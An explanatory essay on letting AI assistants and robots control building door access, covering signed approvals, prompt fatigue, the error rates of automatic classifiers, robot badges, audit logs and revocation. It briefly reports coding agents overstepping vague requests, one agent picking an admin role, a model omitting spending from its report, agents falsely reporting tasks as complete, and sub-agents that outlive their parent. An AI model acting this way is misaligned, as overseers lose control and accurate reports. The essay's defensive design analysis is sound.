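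A signature proves that Maya approved these exact details only if her phone displayed them. Yu and colleagues therefore require trusted software on her side to produce the display from the operation itself and leave nothing out. If the assistant could write the text on her screen, Maya might read "third floor" and sign an approval for the server room. European banks face a similar problem with online payments, and they tie each approval to an amount and a payee.

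The phone and the custodian must also encode the operation in the same unambiguous format. If the format omits the time zone, a pass for 10:00 in London and one for 10:00 in Berlin produce the same fingerprint, so a signature for one works for the other.

SUDP lets Maya approve an ordered list of operations with one signature. For example, she could approve creating Jonas's pass and then emailing him the code. She sees the whole list, and the custodian checks each operation against it.

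#### When Maya approves "help Jonas"

Suppose Maya is walking into a meeting when a prompt appears that reads "Help Jonas with his visit?", and she taps yes. The prompt doesn't specify a door, hours or number of uses, so the assistant chooses them. It could issue the third-floor pass or add Jonas to the facilities staff group, and in either case the log would show that Maya had approved it. If she has two contacts called Jonas, the assistant also chooses which one gets access. Signing the prompt wouldn't help, because its wording would still be ambiguous.

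Coding agents have stretched vague requests in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

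A legitimate goal such as "Help Jonas" becomes dangerous when software treats it as approval for whatever the assistant does next. The automatic reviewer for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is stricter. It treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

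Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

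The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read carefully than Maya does when the door is in her own building. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts when it published the study. But the testers caught only 5% of dangerous requests, so even people who caught several times as many would miss most of them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, describes the same habit among software practitioners. They reported giving up on reviewing prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and some clicked through familiar ones. A system that learns Maya's preferences from her past approvals might therefore be learning from decisions she was too busy to consider.

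Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Maya would learn just as little from a prompt that reads "Update access group 4".

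Even when a prompt gives full details of a request, the person approving it can miss the combined effect of several requests. Suppose contractors may spend at most four hours a day on the third floor, and the assistant asks for three two-hour passes for Jonas, one after another. Each pass is within the limit, but the third brings the total to six hours. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens for this kind of problem, with 80 volunteers making 12 decisions each. The plainest screen omits the details of the call. The two fullest contain the same facts, but one lists earlier actions by time and the other links them to their combined consequence. Maya would need a screen like the last one to notice that Jonas's passes exceed the limit.

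Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than safety, but they evidently read them. Maya would probably read one proposal for Jonas's whole visit more carefully than six prompts for its parts.

### Ways to ask less often

The door software could ask for Maya's approval only when the assistant requests more access than she has granted. Progent's solver already checks for this. Once she had approved Jonas's visit, the assistant could create the pass or shorten the hours without asking. But the software wouldn't alert her if the assistant misused the access she had granted, such as by sending an entry code to a stranger.

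She could also let the assistant reuse an approval. If Jonas comes every Thursday in December, she could approve the same door and hours for each visit, with an end date. SUDP supports this by letting her set the number of uses. Yu and colleagues reserve unlimited use for low-risk repeated jobs such as reading an inbox. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Janus that first applies the user's lasting rules, then sends any call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user.

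The "don't ask again" button in an assistant app can approve much more than it appears to, because it may cover every call to a tool, whatever the details. In one mode of the third UniFi connector on Glama, every change goes through a single tool, so clicking the button for Jonas's pass might approve every later change.

#### Automatic classifiers

An automatic classifier is a model that reviews each action in place of the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they might contain hostile text. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders it. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the person has to take over.

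The table gives error rates from Anthropic's two articles. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the rows aren't all for the same version.

| What the classifier reviewed | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding what its user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
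| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not reported | Missed 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for Maya, since the agents in those cases were trying to help. It is about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A classifier could also mistake "help Jonas" for consent.

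The classifier still did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, while they blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, hardly more than the 937 that the classifier blocked by itself.

In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. A similar classifier could stop an assistant from adding Jonas to the staff group when Maya asked for a two-hour pass. But none of these tests involved doors, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so Maya can't assume that her app will request her approval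 before each unlock.

#### A second approver for the server room

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is to prefer a mechanism that needs two keys to one that needs a single key. The building's rules currently keep assistants out of the server room. The organisation could instead allow a single unlock if both Maya and the person responsible for the room approve it. Then neither a thief with Maya's phone nor Maya herself, acting in a hurry, could open the room alone.

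A second careless approver catches few of the bad requests that the first one misses. If the two miss a bad request with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, independently of each other, both miss it with probability *m*₁*m*₂. Two people as inattentive as the testers would let through 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75%, of dangerous requests. If the second person sees that Maya has already agreed and relaxes, even more will get through. Each approver should therefore see the full operation but not the other's answer.

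Some products can send a request to a separate reviewer. *Access Request MCP overview*, from the authorisation company Permit.io, describes an approval that gives the requester a temporary role, which the tool removes after the action succeeds. If the tool crashes just after unlocking the door, the role could remain and allow another unlock. Cancelling the approval before the unlock avoids this, but if the unlock then fails, the requester must ask for approval again.

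### For and against fewer prompts

The main argument for fewer approval prompts is that a person who answers hundreds of them stops reading and may end up allowing everything. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

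Still, an approval prompt may be the only way Maya finds out that something is wrong before a door unlocks, and an unlock can't be undone once a stranger has walked in. If someone forges an email from Jonas, a prompt asking her to approve a change to his entry code could lead her to call him. Without the prompt, the decision is left to a rule or a classifier, and a classifier's blind spot affects every building that uses it.

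The number of prompts matters a great deal. A coding agent may need dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while Maya's assistant might need three or four. She can reasonably approve each visitor's grant and each extension beyond it, and leave the steps in between to the policy check. Her employer could test whether she still reads the prompts by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally showing her an obviously wrong request, which the software would never carry out, to see whether she refuses.

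## Robots at doors, and the people who let them in

People also grant access without an approval prompt when they hold a door open. Robots now reach the same doors. Some have their own badges, and others need a passer-by to let them in.

### How a robot gets through a door

Even an unlocked door can stop a robot that can't push it open. The usual solution is a motor and a sensor, like those at a supermarket entrance, which open the door for anything that approaches. A secure door has to be more selective, so the robot gets its own credential. The door system looks up that credential much as it looks up Maya's badge, and a motor opens the door once the lock releases.

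The chemical company BASF needed a door at its Antwerp plant that would open only for its inspection robot. The robot, a four-legged Spot made by Boston Dynamics, inspects the water treatment works three times a day and then returns to a charging station behind the door. Turck's *Reliable RFID Access Control for Inspection Robots* explains that optical and radar sensors were unsuitable because they reacted to any movement. Instead, Spot carries a radio tag, which a reader detects from up to 1.5 metres away. A small controller opens the door when it recognises the tag and closes it once the robot has docked. Turck, which supplied the equipment, mentions a unique identifier but no secret key, so a buyer should ask whether a copied tag would also work.

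In a 2026 pilot at the Whitegate power station, the site's existing access permissions determine which doors a robot may open. The pilot involves ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots; dormakaba, a lock company; and LEGIC, which makes technology for contactless badges. The system logs the robot's movements, and an administrator can manage its access in the same place as everyone else's.

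Spot can also carry an access credential on security patrols. Security Today's *ASSA ABLOY Forms Partnership with Boston Dynamics to Open More Doors* (2024) notes that Spot previously couldn't easily open access-controlled doors on its own. ASSA ABLOY, another lock company, worked with Boston Dynamics to build a credential into the robot. The credential communicates by Bluetooth with readers from HID, an ASSA ABLOY brand, and works only at compatible automated doors, according to the trade magazine SDM. A credential inside the robot should be harder to remove and reuse than a tag on the outside.

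On November 30, 2026, dormakaba announced a pilot with Terra Robotics at its site in Ennepetal, Germany, to test a cleaning robot with automatic doors and access control. Moneycab's *Dormakaba testet mit Terra Robotics Zugangslösungen für Roboter* reports that the building operator keeps control of the robot's permissions. SecurityInfoWatch's *dormakaba, Terra Robotics Test Access Solutions for Autonomous Robots* (2026) adds that the pilot covers safety requirements as well as security. The companies plan to use what they learn in joint products for selected industries.

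Robots also need to change floors. Mitsubishi Electric's building division plans to launch a service in April 2027 that connects robots to lifts, access control and digital signs in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Mitsubishi Electric to launch building-robot integration service across Asian markets* (2026). A common standard would mean robot makers don't have to build a separate connection for every brand of door. *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists an international project on how robots should communicate with lifts and automatic doorways, but work on it began only in November 2025.

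Many robots still have no badge that could be revoked. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoid identities in carmaking* argues that humanoid robots in factories can physically reach almost everything a human worker can, yet are typically not covered by access control systems. Some robots don't need a motorised door, so a closed door with an ordinary handle won't keep them out. In *Learning to Open and Traverse Doors with a Legged Manipulator*, researchers gave ANYbotics' ANYmal robot an arm and trained it to get through both push and pull doors, which it did in 95% of trials. The inside handle that lets people escape a fire might also let such a robot leave a secure area or open the door for someone waiting outside.

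### What a robot's badge proves

Suppose Maya's building leases a cleaning robot, and at 20:05 a reader accepts its badge at the third-floor door. If the badge is built in, the log is good evidence that the robot was there. But the badge doesn't identify whoever is directing the robot. The robot could be following a stored route, or taking orders from a remote operator or an AI assistant. Anyone who breaks into its software can use its badge. An article in The Robot Report argues that such a breach is far more serious in a chemical plant or a power grid than in a living room, because it could endanger lives.

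Suppose the robot's badge also opens the server room, which the robot cleans on Sundays. Maya's assistant can't open that room, but it can send the robot to clean. If the assistant sends the robot there on Thursday, the door opens because the robot's badge is valid. The robot is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own access on behalf of an assistant that isn't allowed into the room.

The badge doesn't show what the robot is carrying, either. To screen people, dormakaba and the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz have combined an interlock (a small space between two doors that don't open at the same time) with a body scanner. cash.ch's *Dormakaba erweitert Partnerschaft mit Technologieunternehmen Rohde & Schwarz* reports that the scanner detects metal objects, ceramic knives and suspicious liquids, and that tests are under way in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. Robots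 are largely metal, so the scanner would probably need different settings for them. Weighing the cleaning robot could reveal an extra load, but not an item swapped for another of the same weight. A delivery robot's load changes every trip, so someone has to check the contents before it sets off.

Finally, a person may follow the robot in. Robots are often slower than people, and a motorised door has to stay open long enough not to hit them. At BASF's charging station, the door closes only after the robot has docked, which leaves time for someone to step inside. Innok Robotics, a German manufacturer, says its robots make sure that a door or gate has closed behind them. That prevents the door from being left open, but it doesn't show whether someone has followed the robot through.

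### The robot that asked to come in

Security staff call it tailgating when someone follows an authorised person through a door without that person's consent, and piggybacking when the authorised person agrees. A robot without a badge can piggyback if somebody holds the door. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested how often people would let a robot into two Harvard student dormitories.

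In March 2016, researchers at Harvard placed a knee-high wheeled robot beside a door that opened only with a card. Serena Booth, then a student there, controlled it remotely and watched through its camera. As people approached, a synthesised voice asked, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they ignored it and walked on, the robot added "Please!" It moved too slowly to slip in behind them, so it got in only if someone held the door or pressed the wheelchair button.

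The residents had good reason to refuse. Every entrance had a sign discouraging piggybacking, and less than a week before the study, Harvard students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. The robot also had a camera and no way to prove that it was allowed inside.

The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, 47 of them alone and 61 in groups of two to five. In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others it posed as a courier for Robot Grub, an invented delivery company. It carried a box of real cookies on top and said it was making a delivery.

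| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, with no disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, posing as a food delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise had the clearest effect, making individuals four times as likely to let the robot in. Many people had told the researchers that they couldn't work out what the undisguised robot was for, but almost everyone who saw the disguise thought the robot was delivering cookies. An obvious purpose doesn't mean a robot has permission to enter, though, and the company this one appeared to deliver for didn't exist.

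Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust* reports that only one person in the study asked about the robot's access. That person, who was in a group, asked, "Do you have swipe?" The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in. Another participant sensibly ran to fetch the security guard. The guard knew about the experiment and let them both in, but the researchers counted this as a refusal.

#### How much the numbers can bear

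The samples are small. With 3 of 16 individuals helping the undisguised robot, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 43%. For the delivery robot, which 16 of 21 individuals helped, it could be from 55% to 89%. Those ranges don't overlap, so the disguise probably made a difference.

The result for groups is harder to interpret. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by company or kept their doubts to themselves. But a group also has more people who might hold the door. If each person independently helps with probability *q*, a pair lets the robot in with probability

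1 − (1 − *q*)².

If each person independently had a 19% chance of letting the robot in, at least one person in a pair would do so about 34% of the time, far below the 71% that the researchers observed for groups. If the chance were 43%, the top of the plausible range, the figure for a pair would be 68%. Most of the groups were pairs, so the experiment doesn't rule out that groups helped more simply because they had more people.

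The comparison between entering and leaving is also inconclusive. Individuals helped the robot in 19% of the time and out 40% of the time, but the researchers concluded that they were equally likely to do either because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison included only 26 individuals, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and people may well be more careful about letting a robot in.

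The bomb result attracted the most attention. In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either at the door or in the interview afterwards, and the robot got help in 13 of them (87%). It got help in 51% of the other 57 trials. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). If fear of a bomb made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

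The interviews may have created part of the gap. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, which invites a list of fears, but asked people who had refused why they hadn't let the robot through. In 18 trials people declined the interview, so any worry they hadn't voiced at the door went unrecorded. The result suggests that noticing a danger often isn't enough to make someone keep a door shut, but it doesn't show that fear made people more helpful. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger.

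The setting limits the findings too. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, at entrances where people hold the door for each other every day. A receptionist outside a server room might be stricter, though a high-security setting doesn't guarantee it. In a US government test in 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The Harvard study didn't include a person asking to be let in for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the residents trusted robots too much or were just in the habit of holding doors.

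Robots have also become much more familiar since 2016. One participant let the robot in only to make a video for Snapchat, and that sort of curiosity has probably faded. But people who see delivery robots every week may find a fake one more convincing. The researchers called for their experiment to be repeated with other people, places and robots.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) helps explain why people might help a robot, though it isn't a replication. In this field study, a robot in a public place asked passers-by for help when it was uncertain. Five participants said they felt closer to it afterwards, and two preferred a robot that involved them to a fully autonomous one, partly because they felt in control of it. One passer-by changed course to approach the robot after seeing a group interact with it. A robot stuck outside a secure door could win the same sympathy, whether or not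 it is allowed in.

### Limiting the robot and helping the bystander

Each robot needs its own identity, for the same reason Maya's assistant does. If three cleaning robots share one badge, an administrator can't tell from the log which of them entered, and has to shut out all three if she suspects that one has been hijacked. Hijacking is a realistic concern. Booth and colleagues note that researchers have taken control of home and surgical robots in tests.

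The robot's access should also follow the job. Write *C*(*r*) for the robot's clearance, *C*(*s*) for the clearance of whoever sent it, and *D*(*j*) and *S*(*j*) for the doors and hours of job *j*. Door *d* should open for the robot at time *t* only if

*d* ∈ *C*(*r*) ∩ *C*(*s*) ∩ *D*(*j*) and *t* ∈ *S*(*j*).

If the robot is cleaning the third floor between 20:00 and 22:00, its badge works only at the doors on that route during those hours. A long-range reader won't unlock another door when the robot passes it. The assistant can't send the robot into the server room on Thursday, since that room is outside *C*(*s*). Many controllers read only the badge, so the software that dispatches the robot may have to make these checks and turn on the badge's access for each job.

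A secure door can also check that only one robot or person goes through at a time. An interlock does this by keeping the inner door shut until its sensors detect only one occupant, though it must still let people out in a fire. In Maya's building, an interlock might be worth the cost and space at the server room, while a sensor that raises an alarm when a person follows the robot would probably be enough on the third floor. If an employee has to escort the robot, each of them should present a badge so that the system allows for two.

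Bystanders need a way to check whether a robot is authorised. They can't rely on its appearance, because an invented logo and a box of cookies were enough to fool most of the people tested at Harvard. The door system should provide the information instead. A screen beside the reader could show "Cleaning robot 2: allowed here until 22:00", along with reception's number for anyone who isn't sure. The robot's own screen is less trustworthy, because whoever controls the robot may also control its screen.

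Booth and colleagues ask whether helping a robot into a building would always be overtrust once robots have a standard way to prove their authorisation. It usually would be, because a robot with a working badge doesn't need anyone to hold the door. Staff can therefore refuse to let in any robot that asks, and call reception instead. There will be exceptions, such as when the door's motor fails. Reception can then confirm that the robot is expected and send someone to open the door and watch it go through.

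## Recording an agent's access and taking it back

On Friday morning a laptop is missing from the third floor, and the security staff want to know who came in on Thursday. At 10:20 that day the assistant unlocked the third-floor door for Jonas, whose phone had died. Depending on how the building connected the assistant, the log contains one of these entries:

```text
Entry 1
  time       Thursday 10:20:04
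  user       Maya
  action     unlock third floor

Entry 2
  time       Thursday 10:20:04
  user       Maya
  assistant  visitor-assistant, session 7c2
  task       admit Jonas, Thursday 10:00–12:00
  approval   Maya, by phone, Tuesday 09:04
  action     unlock third floor (door 17), once
```

| Question after the incident | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account did the door software accept? | Maya's | Maya's |
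| Did Maya or her assistant send the command? | Can't tell | The assistant |
| Which of the assistant's sessions sent it? | Can't tell | 7c2 |
| Who was the unlock for? | Can't tell | Jonas |
| Did Maya agree to it? | Can't tell | Yes, on Tuesday |
| Who walked through the door? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Roe-Meschke and Johnson illustrate the problem with the shorter entry by imagining an engineer, Joe, whose account closes thousands of bug tickets in an afternoon. Joe has background agents running in three sessions and is also closing tickets by hand. Finding the agent at fault takes half an hour. Repairing the damage is even harder, because the agent's changes look identical to Joe's.

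Cloudflare's WriteGuard logs the person's name along with the program and session that acted. It also logs the calls it blocks, so a refused attempt to open the server room would leave a record. WriteGuard sends its log entries separately from the action, which saves time but means that an action could succeed while its entry goes missing. *Bounded Agents* is stricter and has the system refuse any action it can't record. This suits a door because nobody will notice a few extra milliseconds.

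The security staff could also ask the assistant what it did, but they would need to check its answer. The OpenAI model that spent someone else's test currency left the spending out of its report. An agent can also be wrong without hiding anything. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on 25,930 simulated tasks, many with timeouts and other faults. In 90% of the cases where an agent performed an action twice by mistake, it still reported the task as completed.

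The software that checks or performs the operation should therefore write the log entry. If the assistant filled in the "task" line, Entry 2 would be little more reliable than the assistant's own account. The log should also reveal tampering. One common method stores a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the entry after it.

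Developers usually have to add these controls themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none kept a tamper-evident record of who had delegated what, and none passed a revocation down a chain of agents. MCP's authorisation rules partly covered revocation but did not cover keeping such a record. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, though they acknowledge that the frameworks never claimed to provide them.

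### Cancelling a visit at 09:50

If Maya instead cancels Jonas's visit at 09:50 on Thursday, what she can still prevent depends on how far each part of the visit has progressed.

| What exists at 09:50 | What stops it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A token the assistant hasn't used | The door server checks whether the token has been revoked | The token works until it expires |
| An unlock queued for 10:00 | The door server checks the grant again before acting | The door opens at 10:00 |
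| A visitor pass in Jonas's name | Someone cancels the pass itself | The pass works from 10:00 to 12:00 |
| Jonas's badge record, copied to an offline controller | The controller reconnects and downloads the change | The badge works until its access expires |
| Jonas, already on the third floor | Someone goes to find him | He stays until he chooses to leave |

Shajari's version numbers let the door server reject a queued unlock that Maya approved under an older grant, but her cancellation might arrive during that check. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sending revocations and actions through one ledger, which handles them one at a time. The unlock goes ahead if it comes before the cancellation and can't start if it comes after. This rule held in all 28,200 tests that set the two against each other.

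Revoking the assistant's token doesn't cancel the visitor pass, or any PINs or rule changes the assistant made for the visit. If the log uses Entry 2's format, an administrator can find them by searching it for that task.

Revoking an agent's access has no effect at an offline door controller until the controller reconnects. Verkada's *Offline Operation* explains that the company's controllers keep using the last settings they received, even after a power cut, and download the latest settings within seconds of reconnecting.

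Some locks have no network connection. Genetec's *About managing OSS Standard Offline locks* describes locks that read a person's access rights from the card. By default, the card must renew those rights at a connected reader every seven days. An administrator can add a lost card to a blocklist, but other people's cards have to carry the list to each lock. The locks also write their events onto the card, so a record of Jonas's entry might reach the system days later, or never if he throws the card away.

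Cancelling access doesn't remove anyone who is already inside. If a colleague held the door for Jonas at 09:40, the log may not show that he's there. Locking the door won't solve this, because it must still let him out. The door software should alert reception, and someone should go upstairs to look for him.

### One pass and two sub-agents

If Maya's assistant lets two sub-agents issue one pass each, they can issue two in total. Limits written into tokens don't prevent this. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, the budget in a token limits only that token, so other software has to track the total.

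A shared counter does, if the software checks and reduces it in a single step, as in the unlock rule. Here are the same two sub-agents, A and B, with and without that protection:

| Step | Check first, subtract later | Check and subtract together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees one pass left | A sees one pass left and reserves it |
| 2 | B sees one pass left | B sees none left and stops |
| 3 | A issues a pass and sets the counter to 0 | A issues the pass |
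| 4 | B issues a pass and sets the counter to 0 | |

The assistant could also divide the allowance before the sub-agents start. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, whatever a parent agent gives a child is subtracted from the parent's own allowance. An assistant with only one pass could therefore give it to only one sub-agent. An early version let a parent increase its own allowance by giving a child a negative amount. The developers have fixed this, but anyone writing such a counter could easily make the same mistake.

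Dividing the allowance beforehand also helps if the sub-agents lose contact with each other. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove that if two disconnected agents are both free to use the last shared unit, both might use it. To prevent this, either one agent has to own the unit in advance or both have to wait.

### When a request gets no reply

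Suppose sub-agent A reserves the pass, asks the door software to create it, and gets no reply. The request may have failed, still be running, or have finished without the result being visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026).

If the system assumes failure and returns the pass to the shared allowance, sub-agent B can use it. If A's original request then goes through, Jonas has two passes. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the pass reserved until the door software confirms the outcome. If nobody can establish what happened, the system never returns the pass to the allowance. Jonas may then need Maya to approve another, but her limit still holds.

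A also has to decide whether to try again. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents repeated an equivalent request in 46% of cases after a timeout, and in 58% when the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because the agent can ask for a new one. When Xu and colleagues tested SUDP, the custodian protocol that ties Maya's approval to an exact operation, it blocked reuse of a grant but would issue a second grant from the same approval.

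Checking the list of passes before retrying seems to help A avoid duplicates mainly when the first request has already finished. Li found that the leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs in that case, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way.

Better reasoning can't close that gap. Whether the first request has died or is merely slow, A sees a timeout and no new pass on the list. Any agent that would retry in the first case will also retry in the second, because it can't tell them apart. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request can take up to Δ to finish and the list can lag by λ, A must wait for

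Δ + λ

before it checks. Few services publish a value for Δ.

The better solution is to give the request an identifier, such as "jonas-pass-1", and reuse it on every retry. The door software stores the identifier, so it creates one pass and returns the same pass for each retry. When Li offered identifiers for every action, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the identifier off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

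Ordinary software should therefore choose the identifier based on Maya's approval and attach it. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by asking for two one-hour passes instead of one two-hour pass. An identifier based on the details of the request would then change. This method works only if the door software recognises repeated identifiers, so a buyer should ask whether it does.

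Cancelling the visit stops A from retrying, but the original, unanswered request may still produce a pass at 09:55. A person or program has to check again later for a pass.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

OpenClaw, an AI assistant, can start sub-agents that keep running after their parent finishes or times out. If Maya stops her assistant, its sub-agents may still be running without her realizing it. A separate stop command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it couldn't stop. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* gives a default limit of eight running at once for each session, but a sub-agent that starts others gets its own limit, so the total can grow quickly.

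Stopping a sub-agent works differently in other systems. When a developer aborts a sub-agent in Cloudflare's agent software, the sub-agents below it also stop, but the aborted one restarts the next time something calls it. In software from Nous Research, a cancelled sub-agent keeps running until its next safe point, with the status "cancel requested". It might create a pass before then, so Maya needs to withdraw its authority as well as cancel it.

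Taking back access is complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose Maya's visitor assistant and her deliveries assistant both authorise the same badge helper, which authorises a printing agent run by an outside supplier. If Maya withdraws the visitor assistant's grant to the badge helper, the helper should still be able to work for the deliveries assistant.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the grants as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those it authorises. Write reach(*G*) for every agent that Maya's authority reaches through at least one unbroken path. Withdrawing grant *e* should cut off exactly

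reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

which means the agents she could reach before but can't reach afterwards. In this example, nobody is cut off. A simpler system that cancels everything below the withdrawn grant would stop the badge helper and the printing agent for no good reason. If there were no deliveries assistant, both should stop, but a system that sees only the building's own agents would miss the supplier's.

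Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals of access from test workflows. Cancelling every permission that stemmed from the withdrawn one gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so in 49.0%. They designed the workflows, so the figures don't show how often offices would have this problem. For a door, wrongly stopping a helper is usually safer than wrongly letting it keep access.

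When several grants are withdrawn at once, the system should check them together. If Maya withdraws both grants to the badge helper, it should lose its authority. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find that the other grant still gives the helper authority, so it will cut off no one. In tests on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tried.

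VERA's rule assumes that any one path in the graph is enough to give an agent authority. That would be wrong for a server-room unlock that needs two people's approval, because either person's withdrawal should stop it. The graph must also track each permission separately, so that the badge helper doesn't keep its right to issue Jonas's pass just because it still handles deliveries. VERA can work out who loses authority among 2,000 agents in about two milliseconds, and another system can verify the signed proof in under half a second. VERA doesn't address how long a revocation takes to reach every door.

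### Expiry or revocation

A short expiry time has the advantage of ending access without a message having to reach the door, but active revocation is faster when the message gets through. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the two methods in a simulation of an agent that makes 100 requests per time step and keeps making them after its access is withdrawn.

| Method | Most requests after revocation | Simulated result |
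|---|---|---|
| Wait for a token to expire after 60 steps | speed × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Send a revocation that takes 5 steps to arrive | speed × delay | 500 |
| Make the agent renew its token after 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

The simulation's results follow directly from its formulas, so they add little evidence about real systems. But they do show the value of limiting a token's uses, because working faster doesn't give an agent more of them. Maya's assistant makes few requests, and a single wrong unlock may do harm, so its unlock token should work only once.

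The methods combine well. If a revocation takes time *d* to arrive and the credential has time *T* left, the credential can keep working for at most

min(*d*, *T*).

For a connected door, *d* may be seconds or less. Xu and colleagues' ledger took 0.92 milliseconds on average to process an authorisation. For an offline door, *d* is as long as the outage, limited only by *T*. Avigilon's *What is the Offline Timeout Setting?* describes a setting that lets an administrator choose how many days, up to 30, a disconnected controller will go on accepting cards. Until that period ends, a card revoked during the outage may still open the door.

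### When the authorisation service is down

During an outage, an access control system must either lock out people who should get in or admit some who shouldn't. The right choice is different for an assistant's request than for an employee's badge.

When the authorisation service is down, the assistant's request should fail, because the door server can't check whether Maya has cancelled the visit or another sub-agent has already used the pass. The request shouldn't wait in a queue either, because it could open the door when the service returns, perhaps with nobody there. The ten-second permit in the unlock rule described earlier prevents such a delayed opening.

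Employees' badges should usually keep working for a while from the controller's stored permissions. Otherwise a network fault would lock everyone out, and somebody would probably wedge the door open. Avigilon's controllers work roughly this way. While they are offline, cards keep working until a timeout ends, but remote unlocks and guest passes fail. The drawback is that the card of someone dismissed that morning may still open the door, while Jonas's valid guest pass won't.

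Taking access back also depends on how each door stores permissions. According to Michigan Tech's *Card Services Offline Swipe Access*, most of the university's doors download a list of cards during the day, but some store only the last few cards used. These doors could admit someone who lost access after their last visit and refuse an authorised person who hasn't been there recently. That might be tolerable for a lobby, but the server room should have a full list and a short timeout.

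People inside must still be able to leave, whatever the setting. If Jonas arrives during an outage, the receptionist can phone Maya, ask an employee to take him upstairs, and write down the time so someone can add it to the log later.
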